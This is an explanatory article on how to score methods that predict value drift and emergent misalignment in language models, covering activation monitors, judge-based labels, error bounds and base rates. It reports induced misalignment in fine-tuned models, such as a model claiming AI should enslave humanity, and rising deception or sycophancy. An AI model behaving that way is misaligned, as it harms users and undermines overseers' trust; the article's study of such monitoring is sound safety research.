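# Scoring predictors of AI value drift when real cases are rare or unlabelled

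## What value-drift predictors are and why they are hard to score

A value-drift predictor is a method that warns, before harm occurs, that an AI model's values are changing or about to change. Researchers have built such methods mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The worry is that a model that behaves well today may not do so after many rounds of further training. The essay *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* hypothesizes that an AI system that starts out aligned, meaning it acts as its developers intend, will generally drift into misalignment after enough successive modifications, even if developers select each modification for alignment using fixed but unreliable metrics. Its author does not think the hypothesis always holds, but a developer who takes it at all seriously would want some warning.

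It is hard to know how far to trust a predictor's warning. A developer may stop an expensive training run or delay a release because of an alarm, or go ahead because there wasn't one. It would be easy to work out how often the predictor is right with several hundred past cases, each reliably labelled to show whether the model's values had changed, but developers have almost no confirmed cases of drift and many records that nobody has checked.

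### Value drift and drift events

Researchers infer a language model's values from what it writes, because the model contains no list of values to compare over time. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, ask a model 550 contested questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and collect five answers to each. A second model, GPT-4o, then classifies each answer as support, neutral or oppose. The researchers treat the average probability of each stance on a topic as the model's value on that topic, and define drift as a change in those averages during training.

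Value drift is a lasting change in the values a model expresses in its behaviour, arising during training, updating or use. Much of it comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers fine-tune models before release. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that developers also update released models without changing their names, and that businesses fine-tune them again for work such as customer service. Models that keep learning from their users can also drift during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how such a model diverges from the version that evaluators tested, without any deliberate update.

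Ordinary training can cause drift. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama-3 model on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and neared its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that fine-tuned models exaggerate the balance of opinion in their training data on questions the data covers. Neither change is necessarily harmful. The forum post *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes a more worrying case, in which the openly released model Olmo-3 became less safe after a standard stage of its training.

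Most predictors look for a more dramatic change called emergent misalignment, in which broad harmful behaviour appears after training on a narrow task. In the best-known example, which Kaplan recounts, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions then included the claim that AI should enslave humanity.

Researchers follow such a change by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, during a run (one complete training of one model). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracks models through 40 steps of training on insecure code. In a run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the alignment score barely moved until step 8 and then fell sharply. Two runs of Qwen3-235B differed only in their random seed, yet misalignment appeared after step 12 in one and after step 24 in the other.

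Scores vary from checkpoint to checkpoint even when nothing important has happened. A test therefore needs a threshold, fixed in advance, above which a change in measured behaviour counts as a drift event. Each run then either has a drift event or does not, so one can mark the predictor right or wrong.

### Detecting and predicting

Detection concerns drift that has already appeared in behaviour, while prediction concerns drift that has not yet appeared or that nobody has yet measured. The distinction is not sharp, because whether drift appears depends on how one looks for it.

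Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice containing varying shares of subtly harmful material. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training set was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew, and its internal state had also shifted steadily. A method that raised an alarm based on that internal state would count as a predictor if the developer tested behaviour with reasoning on, but only as a detector if the developer tested with it off. A weak behavioural test can therefore make a method look better at prediction than it is, so a prediction score means little unless the developer also reports how they measured behaviour.

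### What predictors take as input

Some predictors work from the training data, before the run begins. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy (flattering the user), by more than harmless fine-tuning does. In their best forecaster, a language model samples the dataset, reports any corrupting patterns, and rates how coherently and broadly the examples push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines those ratings with how often that failure emerged in earlier runs and how often the target model already shows it.

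Inspecting training data can fail to predict drift when the examples look innocent. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used datasets that people and language models had screened to remove any visible trace of a bias. Fine-tuning on one of them raised the rate at which Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%, though neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o had found a problem in the data. The paper's own method takes the model before fine-tuning, averages its internal representation of the data, and adds that average back in while the model answers test questions. For the Reagan dataset, it correctly predicted a rise, but only to 22%. For a dataset about New York City, it predicted a rise, but the true rate collapsed. The paper also reports the best result over a range of strengths for the added signal, and the best strength is hard to choose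 without knowing the outcome.

Other predictors use activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can compare these between the original model and a checkpoint. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracks their movement along directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) fine-tuned small models on medical data with a controlled share of harmful advice. His method separated contaminated models from clean ones when only 1% of the examples were harmful, whereas a method that looked at generated text found nothing below 7.5%. This is good evidence that internal changes can come before visible ones, but weaker evidence that the method predicts drift, because the label in Parekh's test is whether the data contained harmful examples. A model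 with 1% contamination might never have a drift event. Activation methods also need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

A predictor can also work from simulated or sampled behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, used at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders count the misbehaviour in these replies, and the resulting rate is the forecast for the model after release. The method needs no theory of what drift looks like inside a network, but it does need a finished or nearly finished model, so its warning comes later than one from the training data.

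### Reading a score

The simplest test of a predictor, whatever its input, compares its alarms with outcomes. In an invented example, a developer applies a predictor to 100 runs and then measures behaviour at the end of each.

| | Drift event | No drift event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| No alarm | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of real drift events for which the predictor raised no alarm, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet runs for which it raised one, here 18 of 90, also 20%. Precision is the share of alarms that go with real drift, here 8 of 26, or about 31%. Although the predictor catches 80% of drift events, more than two in three of its alarms are false because quiet runs outnumber drifting ones by nine to one.

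Accuracy is a poor guide here because the predictor is right in 80 runs of 100, while one that never raised an alarm would be right in 90. The same problem occurs in real tests. Only about 22% of the test cases in Chen and colleagues' benchmark turned out misaligned, so always answering "no" would have scored about 78%. Before reporting accuracy, they built a separate test set in which half the cases were misaligned.

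Many predictors give a score instead of a yes or no, and the usual summary of their performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the predictor scores a randomly chosen drifting run above a randomly chosen quiet one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose two drifting runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three quiet runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of a drifting run and a quiet one, the drifting run scores higher in all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

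Chen and colleagues' forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 on models and datasets that were new to it, while leading language models that were only prompted for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. But AUROC measures only how well a predictor ranks cases. One of those language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked cases almost as well as the forecaster (0.785) when given its four input signals, but its probabilities were much further from the outcomes. AUROC also does not set the threshold for raising an alarm, and the miss rate, false-alarm rate and precision all depend on that threshold.

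### Why cases are few and labels fewer

Filling in such a table requires drift events, which developers tend to remove. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how a developer who sees bad behaviour mid-run may repair the faulty part of the training and restart from an earlier point, or add data meant to overwrite the behaviour. Either response may be sensible, but nobody then learns how the original run would have ended. A trusted predictor makes this worse, because a developer who stops a run when the predictor raises an alarm can't find out whether the alarm was right.

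Little of this history becomes public. Training records are commercially sensitive, and Apollo Research argues that the final checkpoint may not show how earlier ones behaved. Developers rarely publish accounts such as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces a chatbot's growing use of goblin metaphors. Releases are also infrequent, and each provides only one outcome for any given behaviour. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but these came from only four releases. More conversations from those releases would give a more precise rate of misbehaviour for each, but there would still be only four outcomes per behaviour.

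Researchers get around the shortage of real cases by creating their own. They deliberately train a model, called a model organism, to show an unwanted behaviour so that they can study it. Drift produced this way is called induced drift, while natural drift arises from ordinary training or use without anyone intending it. Kaplan's harmful medical advice and Parekh's contaminated datasets both involve induced drift. Such experiments can supply as many cases as the budget allows, each with a known cause. A predictor's score on these cases applies to natural drift only to the extent that induced and natural drift are similar, and their similarity is an assumption until someone tests it.

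Labelling is a separate problem, because companies' enormous logs of model behaviour don't record whether a model's values changed. Kaplan argues that asking the model doesn't help, since its description of itself comes from the same parameters that may have changed. Researchers therefore mostly use a second model as a judge, and people check only a sample of its verdicts. For *Value Drifts*, two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them, which supports its verdicts on those questions but leaves the others unchecked. In the OpenAI study, an automated grader produced every misbehaviour label.

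Small changes are the hardest to label. In Kaplan's example, a measured misalignment rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The model answers differently each time and the judge makes mistakes, so one cannot tell whether the rise is real without knowing the size of both effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that measured rates depend on the choice of judge and scoring threshold, and that misalignment is hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability after fine-tuning. If a real change is wrongly labelled as no change, a predictor that correctly warned of it is scored as having raised a false alarm.

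For example, the Moral Anchor System's published score is very weak evidence of how well it would predict real drift. Ravindran (2025) proposes the system in *Moral Anchor System* as a general safeguard for AI assistants. It combines a statistical monitor of an agent's "value state" with a neural network that forecasts how that state will change. Ravindran tested it on simple agents that learn by trial and error to cross a five-by-five maze, and simulated drift by adding random noise to the table of numbers the agents use to choose their moves.

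In the abstract, Ravindran reports 85% detection accuracy and a false-alarm rate that falls to 0.08, but the detailed results are much weaker. Across the settings he tried, the system flagged 64% to 73% of the steps with drift and 55% to 59% of the steps without it. An alarm that sounded at random on 60% of all steps would do only somewhat worse. The "drift reduction" of up to 73% is the detection rate written as a percentage, so it does not measure how much drift the system prevented. Ravindran acknowledges that language models may require further validation. Even perfect scores in the maze could not have provided that validation, because noise in a small table of moves has little in common with what fine-tuning does to a language model.

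## What counts as a drift event, and how many cases a test has

The trait-space monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built had a far more rigorous test than the Moral Anchor System. They ran it on real language models, fixed the drift threshold in advance, and kept the test data separate from the data used to build it. The monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of safe ones. How far we can trust these figures depends on how the researchers decided that a model had drifted and how many separate cases they had.

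### How the monitor works

The monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, Nghiem and colleagues prepared five instructions that express it and five that contradict it. They paired every instruction with 30 questions, ran the 300 combinations through the model before fine-tuning, and recorded the activations at one chosen layer at the end of each prompt. To get the trait's direction, they subtracted the average activation under the contradicting instructions from the average under the expressing ones and scaled the result to length one.

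During fine-tuning they stop every ten steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the checkpoint and average the activations. If h(k) is that average at checkpoint k, h(0) is the average before fine-tuning and d is a trait's direction, the drift along the trait is

Δs(k) = h(k) · d − h(0) · d

The dot product measures how far a point lies along a direction, so Δs is positive when fine-tuning has moved the model towards the trait and negative when it has moved the model away. The seven values of Δs form the drift vector. The researchers divide this vector by the length of h(0) because activation size varies about eightyfold between models.

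To turn drift vectors into warnings, they fine-tuned each model on four calibration datasets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the model sometimes complies with harmful requests. This gave 156 checkpoints per model, each with a drift vector and a measured rate of misaligned answers. They then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the rate from the vector. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimated rate exceeds 6%.

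The model answers 72 open-ended questions once each, including one that offers it a single wish. GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. The researchers discard refusals, stray code and answers that score below 50 for coherence. They then calculate the measured rate, which is the share of the remaining answers that score below 30 for alignment. They label a checkpoint dangerous if its rate exceeds 6%, so a run has a drift event at its first dangerous checkpoint.

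### The test and its result

For the test, Nghiem and colleagues used three datasets that they had not used in calibration: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on each dataset with three random seeds, for a total of 36 runs. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each run had 13 checkpoints, and 217 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous.

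The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised a false alarm at 5 of the 251 safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.989. The researchers fitted the same kinds of model to other inputs for comparison.

| Input to the monitor | Fitted model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
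| Seven traits | Ridge (linear) regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| One "evil persona" direction | Ridge regression | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Main axis of drift only | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total movement of activations | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Training loss, which developers already log, misses nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints. The random forest's miss rate also depends on the choice of traits. It was 36.9% with seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% with seven random directions.

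The fitted model matters about as much as the input. Gradient boosting, another method built from decision trees, raised 29 false alarms on the same seven numbers, compared with 5 for the random forest. A developer could hardly have predicted this from the calibration data. In cross-validation on that data, the random forest had very slightly better accuracy, but gradient boosting had the better AUROC (0.916 against 0.889).

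### How the threshold shapes the event

Nghiem and colleagues chose a 6% threshold because it is above the roughly 1.4% they expect from noise in an unmodified model and below the roughly 8% at which misalignment becomes obvious. They also tried other thresholds on the calibration data, predicting each seed's runs from those of the other two seeds.

| Threshold | Dangerous checkpoints (of 624) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
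|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 402 | 14.9% | 17.6% |
| 4% | 227 | 18.9% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 188 | 16.0% | 1.4% |
| 6% | 167 | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 114 | 12.3% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 75 | 38.7% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 13 | 84.6% | 0.2% |

Raising the threshold from 5% to 6% removes 21 checkpoints from the dangerous class and nearly halves the miss rate, although the fine-tuned models and their drift vectors don't change. The researchers chose 6% for its lower miss rate, even though their summary score was marginally better at 5% (93.6% against 93.4%). They made the choice without looking at the test data, which is good practice. But the 6% threshold also defines which checkpoints count as dangerous, so they chose the definition of the event partly because the monitor does well on it. A developer can avoid this by using separate thresholds for the event and the alarm. The developer sets the event threshold before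 fitting any predictor, based on measurement noise and how much harm they will tolerate, and can tune the alarm threshold freely on calibration data.

With 72 questions, a single answer can decide a label. If all 72 answers count, four misaligned answers give a rate of 5.6% and five give 6.9%. If the researchers discard six answers, four misaligned ones are enough, since 4 of 66 is 6.06%. Discards on this scale are normal. At the final checkpoints, an average of about 66 of the 72 answers received an alignment score from both judges that Nghiem and colleagues compared.

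Chance also moves checkpoints across the threshold. If all 72 answers count and each has a 4% probability of being misaligned, five or more will be misaligned about 16% of the time, and the checkpoint will be labelled "dangerous". If the true probability is 8%, the checkpoint will look safe about 31% of the time. A model that stays at 4% throughout 13 checkpoints has about a 90% chance of crossing the threshold at least once. Requiring two crossings in a row lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 24% and fits better with the idea of drift as a lasting change. The 12 quiet runs in this test never crossed 6%, so their true rates were probably well below 4%.

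### How the judge and the questions shape it

To check the labels, Nghiem and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, regrade the stored answers from the last checkpoint of each run. The two judges agreed on which side of 6% each of the 36 checkpoints fell. They agreed less on whether individual answers were misaligned, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Disagreements partly cancel out over 72 answers, and a model that is going to drift has usually done so by the end of a run. The regrading is therefore good evidence of which runs drifted, but weaker evidence of when, because it leaves out the checkpoints around the time a run crossed 6%, where one or two disputed answers could change the recorded time of drift.

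Changing the questions made more difference. The researchers also gave every checkpoint a separate test of 140 prompts covering the seven traits, with its own judge and marking scheme, and counted a fall of 0.10 in the score as dangerous. Against these labels, the monitor's miss rate was 4.4% overall, but 20.9% for Qwen and below 1.5% for the other three models.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* addresses the problem with a benchmark, EMERGE, that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. The benchmark has 3,202 test items, a marking scheme for each behaviour, and two judges from different model families, with the usual cut-offs of 50 for coherence and 30 for alignment. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, then tested the resulting 104 models on both EMERGE and the eight questions that most studies of emergent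 misalignment use.

Often only one of the two measures shows a change. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions, but their score for discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The same run can therefore count as a drift event on one test but not on another, which will change a predictor's miss rate.

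EMERGE also measures change from the original model instead of the final rate alone. This matters when a model starts high. The misalignment rate of Qwen3.8-27B on the benchmark was 13.5% before any fine-tuning, so a fixed limit of 6% would have declared it dangerous from the start. The benchmark reports each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

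*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines a case of natural drift in Olmo-3. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised the rate at which the model complied with harmful roleplay requests from 39.3% to 70.0%. The rate rose 30.7 points and could have risen at most 60.7, so the shift is 0.51. The same 30.7-point rise from a starting rate of 1% would give a shift of 0.31.

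However, the formula magnifies noise in behaviours that are already common. Untouched models in the EMERGE study had deception rates between 46% and 70%. At 70%, a rise of three points produces a shift of 0.10, while a behaviour that starts at 2% must rise by almost ten points for the same shift. A small inconsistency in a judge could therefore be mistaken for drift when the starting rate is high.

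EMERGE's error margins also understate the uncertainty in its results. The interval for Gemma-3-12B's average shift, 0.213 to 0.225, reflects only the choice of test items. EMERGE trained each combination of model and dataset once, so the interval leaves out variation between training runs. The random seed can change the result a great deal, as the two runs of Qwen3-235B in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* showed.

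### Why 468 checkpoints are not 468 cases

The 13 checkpoints of a run share a model, a dataset and a seed, so a monitor that misjudges one of them is likely to misjudge its neighbours. A monitor also tends to make the same mistake on runs that differ only in their seed. Three of the trait-space monitor's four misses came from Gemma on the subtly wrong advice, one for each of the three seeds. Three of its five false alarms came from Llama on the financial advice, again one per seed.

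The usual error margin for a percentage is too narrow here because it is calculated as if every case were independent. Nghiem and colleagues use a cluster bootstrap instead. They draw 36 runs at random from their 36, with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. They include all 13 checkpoints each time a run is drawn. They then calculate the miss rate in this sample, repeat the whole procedure many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

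Ridge regression missed 36 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, or 16.6%. If the checkpoints were independent, the 95% interval would be about 12% to 22%, but the cluster bootstrap gives 5.8% to 29.6%, about what fewer than 40 independent checkpoints would give. For the random forest, the intervals are 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and 0.4% to 4.4% for false alarms.

Even these intervals describe only new draws from the same four models and three datasets, and datasets differ a great deal. When Nghiem and colleagues left out each calibration dataset in turn and predicted it from the other three, the average of the monitor's success rates on dangerous and safe checkpoints was only 71.7%.

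The bootstrap also fails when a test contains no errors, because resampling cannot produce an error that never occurred. One of the comparison monitors, a random forest that takes seven data-driven directions as input, raised no false alarms at the 251 safe checkpoints. Its bootstrap interval for the false-alarm rate is therefore 0.0% to 0.0%, even though the true rate could be above zero.

### What a test without errors can prove

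An exact binomial bound handles this case. Suppose a predictor's true false-alarm rate is p and the test has n independent quiet runs. The chance of seeing no false alarm is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this bound, a clean result would happen less than one time in twenty. The bound is one-sided because it limits only how bad the predictor could be.

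The trait-space monitor raised five false alarms, all in runs that later crossed 6%, and none in the 12 quiet runs. With no false alarms in 12 runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of quiet runs with a false alarm is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22.1%. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 22% of quiet runs could therefore still have produced this result. One false alarm among the 12 would have raised the bound to about 34%.

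If a developer has confirmed five cases of natural drift and a predictor raised an alarm in all five, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. A predictor that misses two in every five drift events still has about an 8% chance of catching five in a row. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 events without a miss, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

The formula assumes independent cases, so someone has to decide what counts as a case, and the bounds depend heavily on that choice. In the trait-space test, all 12 quiet runs used the number sequences and all 24 drifting runs used one of the two advice datasets. The monitor raised an alarm in every drifting run, but in four of them only after the crossing.

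| Unit treated as one case | Quiet cases | Upper bound on false alarms | Drifting cases | Upper bound on misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 12 | 22% | 24 | 12% |
| Combination of model and dataset | 4 | 53% | 8 | 31% |
| Dataset | 1 | 95% | 2 | 78% |

The first row applies to a developer who will fine-tune the same models on the same data with new seeds, which is rarely the case of interest. A developer with a new dataset is closer to the last row, where the test provides almost no evidence. The last row's count is strict, because a dataset tried on four models offers more evidence than a dataset tried on one. Still, a monitor that could only distinguish advice from numbers would have sorted all 36 runs correctly.

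Quiet cases also vary in how hard they are. The number sequences barely moved the models' activations, so a monitor that watches activations had little to detect. Nghiem and colleagues' matched control is a harder test because its harmless training does move the activations. Qwen3.8-27B in the EMERGE study also calls for caution, since its misalignment rate rose only from 13.5% to 13.7% after fine-tuning. The study suggests that LoRA may have had little effect on the model's unusual architecture. Almost any predictor would probably raise no alarm on its 13 runs and be scored as correct on all of them.

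For a fixed budget, adding new datasets and models improves a test of a predictor more than adding seeds does. EMERGE's 104 combinations would make a broader test set than 12 combinations run three times each, but only repeated seeds can show whether an outcome is reliable.

### Scoring the amount of change

Classifying runs by a threshold discards much of the information in them. A run that ends with 5% misaligned answers and one that ends with none both count as having no drift event. A test can instead score how well a predictor forecasts the amount of change, which can be measured in every run.

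Bhatia and colleagues measure drift in two ways. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability over a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

In one of their experiments, they trained the same small Llama-3 model with three algorithms on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer always supported a given position. On immigration, support rose by 0.53 with DPO, by 0.15 with SimPO, a simpler related method, and by 0.00 with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that penalizes departures from the starting model. A predictor that looked only at the training data would have made the same forecast for all three, and the magnitudes let us measure how wrong it would have been in each case.

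Drift time is harder to use, because even a flat curve has a highest point and so gets a drift time. In one PPO run, opposition on abortion changed by only 0.01, but the drift time was 0.21. Asking fewer questions also widens the confidence interval, which makes the change seem to happen sooner. It makes sense to score drift time only where the magnitude clearly exceeds the noise.

Even without a threshold, someone still has to judge how much drift is large. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift caused by standard preference data as minimal. Yet support on climate change rose by 0.27 with SimPO on one such dataset, more than the 0.15 rise on immigration that they cite as an effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

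A predictor can also forecast which values will change most. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* uses a test of 43,960 questions, each making a model choose implicitly between two of 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. A judge model marks the answers, and a statistical model turns the results into a score for each value. To predict the effect of DPO, the researchers subtract the model's activations on each rejected answer from those on the preferred one, average the differences over the dataset, and measure how far the average points towards each value. They compare the predicted order of the changes with the actual order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

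*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) reports a correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes in 265 values during Olmo-3's DPO stage. Many of these values fell together because DPO made Olmo-3 refuse less, and a refusal is the answer that expresses them most strongly. Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the change was due to refusal and that their method was probably just picking this up. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than 265 separate successful forecasts would be.

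*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, which describes its overall results as somewhat inconclusive, rewrote the test so that it no longer invited refusals. The values still tended to move together, apparently because of some broader "safety" factor, so a run has far fewer independent outcomes than values, just as the trait-space test has far fewer cases than checkpoints. *may research note* applies EMERGE's formula to models trained to prioritize one of nine constraints. It too has fewer independent cases than its count suggests, because the 72 pairs of constraints over which it compares methods come from nine kinds of training.

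The measurements can also shift for reasons unrelated to training. Tang, Pan and colleagues, in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, find that a model's ranking of values changes with the prompting. Anyone scoring a predictor this way needs to hold the prompts fixed, and to measure how much the ranking varies between wordings when the model has not changed.

It is less clear whether success at predicting ordinary change is evidence that a method can predict harmful change. For Olmo-3 it was, to some extent. The model became more willing to comply with harmful roleplay, which was a real safety problem, and predicting fewer refusals would have given useful warning of it. In that case refusal is the right thing to predict, and it is a confounder only when someone claims to have predicted hundreds of separate values.

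The standard eight questions may miss some kinds of harm, such as deception. In the EMERGE study, they closely tracked the overall size of the shift, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but explained only 28% of the variation in deception. A predictor could therefore forecast the overall shift well and still miss a model that was becoming deceptive. Similar amounts of internal change can also accompany very different rates of misaligned answers. Two of Nghiem and colleagues' Llama runs moved almost the same distance along the main axis of drift, but one ended with 4.0% misaligned answers and the other with 29.2%.

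Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether a predictor gets the size of a change right. The method in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* could rank the changes roughly correctly for Llama models fine-tuned on harmful advice, but it could not predict that the models would become as openly misaligned as they did. A high correlation over many ordinary runs is a good reason to test a predictor on scarce drift events, but it cannot replace that test because a miss rate can't be calculated from runs without drift.

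## Base rates and the cost of false alarms

The probability that an alarm is right depends on how common drift is, as well as on the predictor's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Most tests of predictors contain far more drift than a developer would meet in ordinary training. In the test of the trait-space monitor, 46% of checkpoints were dangerous because Nghiem and colleagues chose training data that other researchers had designed to cause misalignment.

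### From error rates to precision

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the precision. Let π be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. A share π(1 − m) of all cases drift and raise an alarm, while a share (1 − π)f stay quiet and raise one anyway. Precision is therefore

precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

In its test, the monitor raised 218 alarms, of which 213 were correct, so its precision was 98%. If a developer uses it where only 1 checkpoint in 100 is dangerous, then among 100,000 checkpoints it catches about 982 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and raises about 1,970 false alarms on the 99,000 safe ones, so its precision is 33%. If only 1 checkpoint in 1,000 is dangerous, it catches 98 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises about 1,990 false alarms, so its precision is about 5%.

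The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 4.4%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be 20% at the lower end of that interval and 2% at the upper end.

An alarm from this monitor multiplies the odds of drift by (1 − m)/f, or about 49, so an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 1 in 50 checkpoints is dangerous. To reach 50% precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Showing that its rate is that low would take roughly 3,000 independent quiet cases without a false alarm.

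These calculations assume that error rates stay the same when the base rate changes, but sometimes they don't. Hospital alarms provide good evidence of this. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the records software in hundreds of US hospitals, scores each patient every 15 minutes for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), yet alerts were less precise for the older patients (13.7% against 22.9%), because their false-alarm rate was 32%, compared with below 1% for the younger ones. If the error rates had been the same for both groups, alerts would have been far more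 precise for the older patients.

The trait-space monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on the instructions used to build it. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt its trait directions 20 times from random subsets of their instructions, using three of each kind instead of five. The false-alarm rate averaged 5.6%, up from 2.0%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that would reduce precision to below 2%.

### Repeated looks and the unit of counting

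A monitor that examines every checkpoint has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 2% per checkpoint and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 13 checkpoints with no drift is 1 − 0.98^13, or about 23%. Over 100 checkpoints, it would be about 87%.

But errors at neighbouring checkpoints tend to occur together, so the same number of false alarms falls in fewer runs. In the monitor's test, 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints came from the 12 quiet runs, and none of these raised a false alarm. If each checkpoint had carried an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, there would have been only about a 4% chance of that result. All five false alarms came from the other 95 safe checkpoints, in runs that later crossed the 6% threshold. The 23% figure is therefore probably too high for quiet runs like these, although 12 runs are too few to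 establish the true rate.

Those five alarms were false if we count by checkpoint, because the model was still below the threshold, but correct if we count by run, because the run did drift. The unit should match the action that an alarm triggers. Checkpoints are the right unit if the developer responds by testing one checkpoint, and runs are the right unit if the developer responds by stopping the run, since a run can only be stopped once however many alarms it raises.

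Changing the unit of evaluation can greatly change a model's measured performance. Tuttle and colleagues first evaluated the sepsis model once per hospital stay and found an AUROC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. They then evaluated it every hour, using its highest score from the past two hours to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the precision to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

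Part of this difference is due to bias in the per-stay method. For patients who developed sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alerts were not counted. For the other patients, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but their stays were usually much shorter (a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days), which left less time for a false alert. A test of a drift predictor would have the same bias if it ignored early alarms in drifting runs and compared those runs with shorter runs that didn't drift.

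### AUROC and precision-recall curves

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, because it compares drifting and quiet cases one pair at a time. In the earlier example, with drifting runs at 0.9 and 0.4 and quiet runs at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, AUROC was 0.83. It would still be 0.83 with ten quiet runs at each of the three quiet scores, but a threshold low enough to catch both drifting runs would then raise ten false alarms instead of one, and precision would fall from 67% to 17%.

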